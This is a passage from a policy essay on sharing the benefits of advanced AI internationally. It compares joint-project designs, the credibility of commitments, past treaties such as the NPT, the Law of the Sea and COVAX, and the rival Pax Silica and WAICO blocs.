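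*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has five classes of stock and sold only one to the public. That class carries 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven founders control the other 50.1% through a single special share, and a trust with its own special share elects most of the board. Amazon and Google will together own 28.4% of the company through non-voting shares, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* values at hundreds of billions of dollars.

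The host government can override every shareholder. It can block a product, halt development, tax the profits, cap foreign ownership or limit foreign investors' voting rights. In a full version of Bostrom's model, the US would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell, but would keep its power to regulate. The US used that power in June 2026 with an order that made Anthropic suspend two models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar actions could follow, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). If the government repeated the order, a pension fund in Toronto would keep its Anthropic shares while its Canadian staff lost access to the models.

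### Partnerships with and without the US

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would put governments in charge but give allies no formal votes. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* he expects the US to make the decisions in an allied partnership, after notifying or consulting the others. Equal votes would risk gridlock or the US being outvoted, which Washington would not accept. The computing clusters would be in the US, under American security.

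His model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35. Countries that paid more got more technology, better chances to bid for contracts and earlier deliveries. The programme is also notorious for running late and over budget.

Allies could always withdraw, and Belfield thinks this would force the US to act in ways most of them could accept. Their leverage is strongest before they hand over their money, chips and researchers. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, but the US denied them access to the bomb afterwards. Japan and South Korea would find it especially hard to withdraw because they depend on American military protection.

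Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile AI races and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

Other countries could also build a project of their own. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", roughly the countries others call middle powers. They argue that these countries must otherwise choose between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind. Members would share a few main research sites, contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences to use the results. The blueprint leaves the founding members to decide voting rules,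 exit rules and whether to release the model weights.

They probably could not afford to keep up. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster about $21 billion, and it counts over €20 billion in EU commitments. Yet Anthropic alone has disclosed about $901 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the US had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the US.

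Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money, and that a project specialising in reliable models could find customers that the leading companies neglect. They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China, but that figure includes people who already work for American companies and might not want to leave. It is easier to accept their more modest claim that even a project that never reached the frontier would train engineers, build data sets and strengthen its members' position in negotiations.

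The partnership would also need American chips, at least at first. The US would have no vote, but it could stop the project from growing by refusing export licences.

### What stops the host from taking over

The four designs differ most in how they would protect the other participants from the country where the machines are.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment | US-led allied partnership | Bridge-power project |
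|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can veto? | The US on everything. Any four founders on major decisions, except under the draft treaty | The host government, and whoever holds enough high-vote shares | The US | Founders would decide. The US could withhold chips |
| Who can leave? | The draft treaty sets no terms | Any shareholder, by selling | Any ally, but perhaps without what it contributed | Founders would decide |
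| Who is paid? | Investors get 90% of profits, countries in good standing 10% | Shareholders, after tax in the host country | Companies and allies, with the US gaining most | Members, mainly through licences and cheap access |
| What stops seizure by the host? | Divided weights, shut-off switches, half the chips outside the US | Legal promises, assets abroad, influential investors, perhaps switches | Mainly the threat that allies will withdraw | Sites in several countries |

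Intelsat for AGI has the strongest technical protection on paper. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founders a piece, and six founders would have to agree to unlock them. The US could not unlock the weights alone, but six other founders could do so without the US, even though the voting rules give it a veto over releasing them. The original Intelsat had no comparable restriction, since it gave its members all the technical information. A participant in a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggested encrypted pieces as a way to share ownership of a model without spreading the ability to run it.

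The second protection is a set of shut-off switches in the data centres, available to the leaders of every founding country. Forethought does not specify how many leaders must act together. If one is enough, a single country such as New Zealand could halt a $1 trillion project over a trade dispute. Bostrom describes a version that avoids this, in which each of several countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres. The data centres keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, they would stop only if at least six countries withheld theirs.

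Even so, the US might refuse to let foreigners switch off machines on its soil. Forethought therefore mentions a milder alternative, where each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The other founders could then punish the US for breaking the agreement, but the US would keep its own chips, which might be enough.

The simplest safeguard is to split the project's computing between countries. Half would be in the US and half in other founding countries, so a US government that seized everything within reach would get only half. Bostrom would similarly place some of a company's data centres and intellectual property abroad. His political safeguard, that rich American shareholders might oppose nationalisation, is less certain because they might care much less if the government compensated only its own citizens. All these protections may also fail once AGI has given the host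 country ways around them.

### Leaving it to companies

The main alternative to a joint project is to let private companies keep developing AI under government regulation. This needs no treaty or public investment. Governments can require safety tests before release, and countries outside the US can set conditions on products sold in their markets. Relying on regulated companies also avoids putting the most advanced AI under one board. Forethought lists greater concentration of power and less innovation among the disadvantages of an international project, and the author names abuse of power and poor, bureaucratic decisions as major worries.

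Private competition can also concentrate power. One company might pull far ahead, perhaps by using its own AI to speed up research, and most of the leading companies are already under the same government. Belfield ranks private development first for feasibility but last for legitimacy, security and safety, in part because companies under commercial pressure don't bear all the harm an accident causes.

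The case for a monopoly depends largely on how suddenly AI improves. If AI could go from human level to far beyond it in months, the ability to pause without being overtaken would be extremely valuable, and only a project with a large lead would have it. If progress is more gradual, governments and companies have time to correct mistakes, and a monopoly gives up the benefits of competition for much less in return. Intelsat for AGI still tentatively favours a joint project, but more hesitantly than when it was first written, partly because a sudden acceleration now seems less likely and partly because commercial incentives may be enough to get companies to solve alignment.

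Outsiders also have to consider prices, which competition among AI companies can lower. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI has cut the price of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut further. Suppose a joint monopoly charged $10 more per person per year than competing companies would. A country of 20 million would pay an extra $200 million a year, and its 0.04% of the equity would make up for this only if the project distributed more than about $520 billion a year. For India's share to cover its extra costs, the project would have to distribute about $1.6 trillion a year. The promise of cheap API access is therefore worth at least as much to outsiders as their free shares.

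## Whether the promises would be kept

The value of promised cheap access and free shares depends on what outsiders can expect to receive after AGI exists. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the party making it could not break it or would be worse off for doing so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives international treaties as an example of where such commitments are useful, since the parties need to trust each other but find it hard to.

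Promises to share the benefits of AGI have an unusual weakness, because developing AGI reduces the cost of breaking them. Suppose the US asks South Korea to stop training frontier models and keep supplying memory chips, and in return promises it $20 billion a year from AGI. If American companies still needed the chips when the payments came due, breaking the promise would cost the US perhaps $60 billion a year in lost supplies, so it would pay. But the payments come due after AGI exists, and by then AGI may have helped American firms make their own memory chips, so that breaking the promise costs only $5 billion a year. The US would then be $15 billion a year better off if it didn't pay.

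South Korea can foresee this before it signs. It could refuse, ask for the money early, or sign and quietly keep its own AI programme going in case the US cheats. But it doesn't need to be certain of payment. If stopping its programme costs South Korea $8 billion a year, a 40% chance of receiving $20 billion is enough to break even. A safeguard that raised the chance from 20% to 50% would therefore make the deal worthwhile.

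In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) analyse a related promise, that the US would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They call South Korea's difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the officials who made a promise may have left office by the time it falls due, or may want different things once they have overwhelming power. A promise to share benefits faces both problems and is more demanding. The US could keep a promise of restraint by doing nothing, but to keep a promise to share benefits it would have to pay South Korea every year.

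Expensive gestures do little to show that a government will keep its promises. Patell and Guest reason that a government planning to cheat gains even more from other countries' trust than an honest one does, so it would pay at least as much for the gesture. If the US spent $10 billion on foreign hospitals, other countries would learn that it wanted their trust, but not what it would do with AGI.

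### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. Patell and Guest use a definition in which the holder could also keep that position indefinitely. This is the extreme case of South Korea's problem, because the holder would face almost no consequences for breaking a promise, then or later. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen points out that if other states believe the US will soon be able to break any agreement with few consequences, they may refuse deals they would otherwise want, even if that belief is wrong.

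*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that no realistic commitment can change states' incentives when they think their survival is at stake. But it sets a high standard, requiring a commitment to make cooperation each side's best choice even if the other cheats. The same paper describes the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather cooperate as long as the other does too. In a trust dilemma, a commitment only has to make each side confident enough that the other will cooperate.

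Nobody knows whether AI can give a country this kind of lead. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what even a technologically superior state can impose on its rivals. A summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, gives the example of a first strike on China that is 95% effective. About 30 of China's roughly 600 warheads would survive, enough to destroy many American cities. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, however, estimates that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, which might let the leading country build enough of it to disarm a rival before the rival could respond.

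The size of the lead matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the US would not automatically dominate China by getting there a week earlier. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good, the US would still have something to lose by breaking its promises to China.

Rivals may also be unsure how much danger they are in. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the US is on course to get one, and that the US would want to use it to destroy them. If Chinese leaders thought each of these had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, they would put the danger at one in eight. A promise that halved the last probability would reduce the danger to one in sixteen. That might be enough to prevent a war, but perhaps not enough to persuade China to give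 up its own AI programme.

A state that expects betrayal may refuse to sign, and Patell and Guest worry that it might also attack first to stop the US from getting the technology. Some strategists hope to turn this fear into a deterrent, with each side ready to sabotage the other's AI projects in response to a bid for dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither the US nor China can carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons.

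This debate hardly matters for most countries. The US could already break a promise to Malawi with few consequences, and Malawi has no nuclear weapons and no realistic way to sabotage an American data centre. Malawi's best protection may be that the country leading in AI still has to deal with other countries, such as a rival that would offer Malawi better terms, or allies that would take a broken promise to Malawi as a warning.

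### Ways to make a promise credible

Reputation is the easiest safeguard to set up. Justen suggests that the US make promises about AI benefits in the next few years and keep them, to give other states a record to judge by. This works only while the US wants something from those states. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the US seemed to gain. They think leaders would still have some reason to keep such a promise, since they might prefer running an admired country to running a tyrannical empire, but probably not enough to make the promise credible on its own.

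A treaty binds later governments as well as the one that signs it, but no court can force a great power to pay. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that most of the punishment for breaking a treaty comes from other countries, which trade and cooperate less with the offender. A treaty therefore weakens as the offender comes to need those countries less. Many treaties also let members leave. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that states' incentives to join may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. That gap could change a great deal between the signing and the first payment.

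Domestic law can also make a promise of restraint harder to break. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes, so that a president who broke such a promise would have to defy American law as well as foreign opinion. They cite three bills on war powers from 2014 to 2023, none of which passed. Such a law would also need careful wording. The 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a short attack by machines.

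Inspection can reveal cheating, but that only helps if somebody can respond. Some benefits are also easier to check than others. A government can easily tell whether $20 billion has arrived, but not whether the model it reaches through an API is the best one the leader has. Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty with checking that the US has no AI capable of crushing its rivals. Inspectors would have to establish what the known systems can do and that no secret ones exist, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the US.

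Two sides can also proceed in small steps, so that neither risks much at once. In Justen's example, China would halt some frontier work without dismantling its programme, and could restart if the US cheated. If two sides divide an exchange worth 100 to each into ten equal steps, a side that cheats at the first step gains perhaps 10 and loses the remaining 90. At the last step there are no future gains to lose, so that step needs some other safeguard. The method also fails if a single advance in AI delivers most of the value. China's ability to restart would also weaken every month as its chips aged, its researchers left and the US moved further ahead.

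In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. The deposit has to be worth more than the owner would gain by cheating. A promise to pay $500 billion a year forever is worth $10 trillion today at a 5% discount rate, so a leader could profit by breaking that promise and losing a $1 trillion deposit. Patell and Guest add that the leader might wait until it got the deposit back and then cheat, or take the deposit back by force.

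One proposal is to use AI chips as a deposit that never needs to be returned. The US would keep a large number of chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If the US broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Many countries could act as host, because even one without the staff to run an American data centre could destroy it. The threat would no longer be effective if the US built so many chips at home that it didn't need the ones abroad.

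If the leader hands over shares in advance, it can cheat only by taking them back, and Bostrom thinks influential co-owners would resist that. But this protection depends on the law of the country where the company is based. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which Russia still owned but could no longer use.

Most outsiders supply nothing essential to advanced AI, but those that do can enforce a promise themselves by withholding their supplies. The Netherlands, for example, could stop ASML from shipping its chip-making machines. Such an embargo would take time to hurt the leader, however, because its existing chips would keep working. If the leader normally replaced a fifth of its chips each year, it would still have 80% of them after a year without new ones. AGI might arrive during that year and help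 the leader build chip-making machines of its own. Suppliers would therefore do better to use their leverage early to get assets that the leader cannot take back. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could also bargain, using the size of its market, which in 2025 was OpenAI's second largest.

The most ambitious option is to make cheating impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The US might build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, whoever asks, and that help build only successors with the same limits. In principle, a similar system could pay outsiders their share automatically. Nobody yet knows how to make AI follow rules this reliably, and ordinary research by a rule-abiding system could still lead to a new weapon. Permanent rules would also be hard to correct if they turned out to be bad. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability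 to make credible commitments is "dual-use". A system that could guarantee a payment could presumably also guarantee retaliation. The divided weights and shut-off switches in Intelsat for AGI are more modest ways to limit what the host can do.

### Peaceful nuclear technology

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the United Nations in December 1953. Under his plan, countries with nuclear material would put some of it in an international bank, and a new agency would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became a major supplier of fuel. The US and the Soviet Union mostly supplied other countries directly, which let them choose the recipients. The US alone exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to about 30 countries, mainly for research reactors.

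The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made peaceful nuclear technology part of a bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Article IV commits all members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and disarming. Neither article sets an amount or a deadline.

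By 2025, about two dozen of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's more than 180 members without nuclear weapons had working nuclear power plants. The IAEA gives technical help to around 150 countries, but in the early 2020s its main fund for this was only about €90 million a year, or €600,000 per country. The world's nuclear arsenals grew from roughly 38,000 warheads in 1970 to 70,000 in 1986, then fell to about 12,000 by 2025. The nuclear powers made these cuts largely because the Cold War ended, and the other members had no way to make them do it sooner.

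The suppliers also kept control of the technology. India had promised to use a Canadian-supplied reactor only for peaceful purposes, but in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to limit sales of the most sensitive equipment, even though Article IV of the treaty called for the fullest possible exchange of nuclear technology. In 2008 the group exempted India from one of its main restrictions, although India had never joined the treaty. The US wanted India as a partner, and that mattered more than decades of compliance by less important countries.

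An AI leader has more reason than a nuclear supplier to offer only access it can withdraw. A reactor takes years to build and needs fuel that a supplier can withhold, and inspectors can visit it. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them in hours at almost no cost, and no inspector could be sure of finding every copy. In 1953 the US government also owned the country's nuclear fuel, but today it may first have to bargain with its own AI developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes these developers as powerful geopolitical actors in their own right. As with nuclear agreements, if an AI agreement obliges the leader only to "facilitate" access, the leader decides how much access to give.

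### Mining the deep seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made much more specific promises. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining, with its own mining company, the Enterprise. Any other company seeking a licence would have to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or developing countries. The company would also have to sell the Enterprise its technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere. It would pay the Authority 5% to 12% of the value of its production, or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits that could reach 70%. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine.

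Most of the countries with the technology did not join. The US, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, and the US had passed a law in 1980 to license its own companies. The Convention still received the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries, and was due to take effect in November 1994. But without the main mining countries, the Authority would have had little to tax and nobody to supply the Enterprise.

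In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining rules. It cancelled the compulsory sale of technology, the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, the limits on production and the detailed payment schedule. The Enterprise would instead have to find technology on the open market or through joint ventures. The agreement also guaranteed a seat on the Authority's council to the country with the largest economy, which was the US. Many rich countries then joined, but the US did not.

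Outsiders therefore lost the technology clause before it ever applied to anyone. By the end of 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 contracts for exploration but none for commercial mining, so it had no royalties to share. The revision is one reason, but deep-sea mining is also technically difficult, and metal prices were low for long periods. The reserved areas survived, but Nauru and Tonga have used them by sponsoring subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up mining licences under the 1980 law, including for international waters, bypassing the Authority.

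Developing countries lost little by spending twelve years on a better deal for seabed mining, because the minerals stayed where they were. AI developers would train several generations of models in that time. Owners also lose different things by sharing. A mining company that hands over half a site has less to mine, while an AI developer that hands over a copy of its model still has the model but may lose its lead. In both cases, countries risk asking for more than the owners of a technology will accept. If only countries without frontier AI sign an agreement to share it, they will have no frontier AI to share, and may have to give up their best terms to bring the owners in.

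### COVAX vaccine deliveries

COVAX is a closer parallel to AI because private companies made the product and a few months' delay mattered a great deal. International health organisations launched it in April 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for participating countries and distribute them fairly. Donors paid for 92 poorer countries, and richer participants paid for themselves. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that managed the purchasing, has published the findings of an independent evaluation of the first two years. 3ie, a research organisation that worked on the evaluation, compared deliveries with the overall target, and Verdict reported on the early shortfall.

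| Deadline | Countries | Target or forecast | Doses delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | All participants | 640 million | 105 million | Verdict |
| December 2021 | All participants | About 2 billion | About 1 billion | 3ie |
| December 2021 | The 92 poorer countries | 950 million | 833 million | Gavi |

Legally binding agreements covered 480 million of the doses in the June forecast, so even binding contracts did not secure delivery on time. The last row looks much better, but deliveries to the poorer countries were small and irregular in the first half of 2021 and rose sharply only in the last quarter. Low-income countries depended on COVAX and got their vaccines much later than rich countries.

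According to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), COVAX distributed nearly two billion COVID-19 vaccine doses, mainly to poorer countries, but did not fully achieve equitable access. COVAX supplied almost 13% of the world's vaccines and 74% of those in low-income countries, according to a shorter version of the evaluation. Yet RTI International reports that only 36.1% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose by the end of 2023. This was partly because supplies arrived late, many countries lacked staff and cold storage, and fewer people wanted the vaccine by the time it was plentiful.

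Donors had pledged over $10 billion to COVAX by the end of 2021, so money was not the main obstacle. Gavi's summary attributes the shortfall to early and aggressive buying by rich countries, India's halt to vaccine exports and possibly manufacturers that gave COVAX lower priority. Like the American order of June 2026 that made Anthropic suspend two models, India's halt stopped a company from supplying foreign customers it had agreed to serve. Concern for reputation did little to prevent any of this, partly because COVAX's managers deliberately avoided criticising governments and companies that undermined fair access.

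The planners had also been too optimistic about how rich countries would behave. A small group designed COVAX quickly, without meaningful involvement from most of the countries it would serve. Gavi approved $775 million in June 2021 to help countries deliver vaccines, but only a small part of the money had reached them by the end of the year. An AI fund could make the same mistake by giving a health ministry free access to a model months before paying for the computers and training its staff need to use it.

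AI should be easier to share than vaccines, because a developer can serve another country without training another model, whereas vaccine makers have to produce every dose. But the developer still needs chips to run the model, and if chips are scarce, rich customers can outbid poor ones, as they did for vaccines. A government can also take away API access overnight, which it cannot do with a vaccine already injected. COVAX's experience is therefore a reason to reserve capacity before a shortage begins and to place some of it where exporting governments cannot block it.

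### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to avoid another such failure with the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and would receive some of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. Under Article 12 (full text in "World and Japan" Database, 2025), each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of what it was producing at the time of a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

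If the participating companies made a billion doses a month, WHO could expect about 200 million a month, at least half of them free. Poorer countries would get these doses while production was under way instead of waiting for rich countries to finish buying. The supply would still be small relative to the number of people who might need it. RTI International's coverage figures imply that the 92 countries COVAX subsidised have about 3.9 billion people, nearly half the world's population.

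The obligation applies only to manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO. The Agreement also calls for technology transfer "as mutually agreed", so a company that owns a vaccine can refuse to show others how to make it. This leaves vaccine owners about as free as the Law of the Sea revision left mining companies.

So far nobody has received anything under the Pandemic Agreement. WHO member states left the detailed terms of Article 12 to an annex, and no country can sign or ratify the Agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). In May 2026 they asked for up to another year to finish it. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with progress but no annex, and that three more rounds are planned from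 January to March. The new goal is to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, the Agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

The US will not be among them unless it changes its policy. The BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reports that American negotiators missed the final discussions after President Trump decided to leave the WHO. American companies could perhaps sign their own contracts, but the US government could restrict their exports in an emergency, as India did in 2021.

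The main dispute is over which side has to trust the other. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then have to publish the sequences with no guarantee of getting the vaccines companies made from them. Sequences are easy to copy, so a country that has released one has given up its leverage. South Korea would be in much the same position if it gave up its AI programme before the US had paid. To address this, the Agreement puts access and benefits "on an equal footing" and has every part of the system start at the same time, but its members still have to agree on contracts that would make this work.

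New outbreaks can begin in any country, so developing countries will have new samples to bargain with. Most outsiders have no similar source of renewed leverage over AI developers, who have already copied much of the world's public text. Agreeing on enforceable terms can also take a long time. The pandemic talks will have lasted about five years if negotiators meet the May 2027 goal, and an AI agreement that took as long could easily arrive after the systems it was supposed to share.

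## How agreements exclude other countries

The members of an AI agreement can keep every promise to each other and still leave other countries worse off. This happens in several ways, which call for different remedies.

Some countries are never invited to join. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that critics fault the US for leaving Canada and Mexico out of Pax Silica, its coalition for AI supply chains. Other countries can take part only under certain conditions. Since 19 November 2026, a Malaysian company has needed a US licence to buy the most advanced American AI chips, while an American-owned company building a data centre nearby has not. Countries can also lose their place for joining a rival coalition. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and its Chinese rival, and US officials have drafted a letter telling partners to choose between the two.

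A deal can also affect people who had no part in making it. The Philippines plans to give Pax Silica its first industrial hub, on 1,620 hectares at New Clark City in Tarlac province. According to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026), critics say the project could damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities. The Philippine government expects to join before the end of the year, whether or not those communities agree. An invitation to join would solve Mexico's problem, but these communities would need compensation or a say in their own government's decision.

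### How two blocs formed

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and electricity to chips and models, and to rely less on China for it. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is not binding. It comes closest to promising access where it says that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It does not define a trusted partner or set an amount, a deadline or a way to settle disputes.

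Ten countries joined the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan reports that 35 countries and regions also signed a looser text that month, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. MLex summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A government that signed it in the hope of getting chips therefore also took a non-binding position on how to regulate the companies that make AI models.

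China proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Its stated aims include making AI safe and fair and bringing its benefits to all humanity, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no G7 or Western European government. Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* reports that any sovereign state can join, whatever its political system. WAICO had 38 members by August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

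Pax Silica selects its members, while WAICO accepts almost any country. In Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, explains that Washington already has a strong network of allies, while Beijing has to attract other countries to build one. This gives some influence to what he calls "swing countries".

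Kazakhstan has joined both the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June, and three weeks later the country became a founding member of WAICO. "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence," President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai the day after the signing. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. As of October, it was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in WAICO.

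In August, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express described an undated draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI statement. The letter told them to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It said countries could not combine Pax Silica with membership in initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it. Reuters could not establish when officials would send the letter, or whether they would change it first.

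By October the State Department was taking a similar position in public, telling reporters that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision. This is slightly softer than the draft, which objected to membership itself. A country that joined WAICO but did little there might satisfy the public version.

Both blocs became more formal in November. China was the first of WAICO's 38 founding members to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) report. Russia's government accepted it too, by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. On 15 November,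 ten Pax Silica countries, including the US, Japan, India and Singapore, signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. China's ambassador in Washington invited the US to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

In early December there was still no public sign that the US had expelled Kazakhstan, or that Kazakhstan had chosen between the two. Singapore has also been considering joining WAICO. If it did, the US would have to decide whether to apply its rule to a much closer partner.

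### What members actually receive

Most of what the two blocs offer is still only planned or announced. The description of Pax Silica's offers below relies mainly on statements by Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of it, quoted in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), and on Bean's August assessment. President Xi Jinping made the Chinese offers, as reported in IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics*.

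| Offer | Bloc | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| AI logistics platform for Panama, $50 million | Pax Silica | Pilot project, announced by June |
| Manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University | Pax Silica | Launched by June |
| Industrial hub in the Philippines | Pax Silica | Still waiting for the country to sign in November |
| Investment fund with Japanese, Singaporean and Emirati money | Pax Silica | Proposed |
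| 5,000 AI training places for developing countries | WAICO | Promised over five years |
| AI centres with ASEAN, the African Union and other groups | WAICO | Promised |
| AI weather system for 30 countries | WAICO | Promised |

The sums and the numbers of training places are small. Even if all 5,000 places were split evenly among WAICO's 37 members other than China, each country would get about 27 a year. Helberg's figure of $50 million for the cost of the Panama project is far more plausible for a pilot in one country than Bean's $50 billion.

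Pax Silica members also have access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to Reuters, while countries that signed only the AI statement have made a symbolic agreement. In the San Francisco Declaration, as published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), ten countries define the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and agree to set up working groups, but they do not promise each other any chips, money or models.

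WAICO had even less to distribute when it began. Daily Sabah noted in July that it had no budget mechanism, no clear list of projects and no binding standards. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. This request suggests that WAICO was not already providing such access.

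The larger benefits come through separate deals with individual countries. Kazakhstan signed an investment agreement worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data centre valley". China has given grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the research group AidData. WAICO has half as many members, so many of those countries got the money without joining. Losing a seat in either bloc would therefore do a country little harm in itself, but the harm would be much greater if the United States also refused chip licences or China stopped lending.

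The New Delhi Declaration, from the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, does not require countries to choose between blocs. The National reports that 86 countries, including the US and China, and two international organisations endorsed it. According to the Indian government, the declaration stresses that all humanity must share equitably in AI's benefits. Its seven themes include wider access to AI resources, secure AI, and science.

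The declaration promotes "voluntary, non-binding frameworks", so a country that could not buy chips in November could not invoke it against the US, which had endorsed it nine months earlier. Both superpowers could accept it largely because it required neither to give anything up. Even so, more than 100 UN member states did not endorse it.

### Export rules that reach third countries

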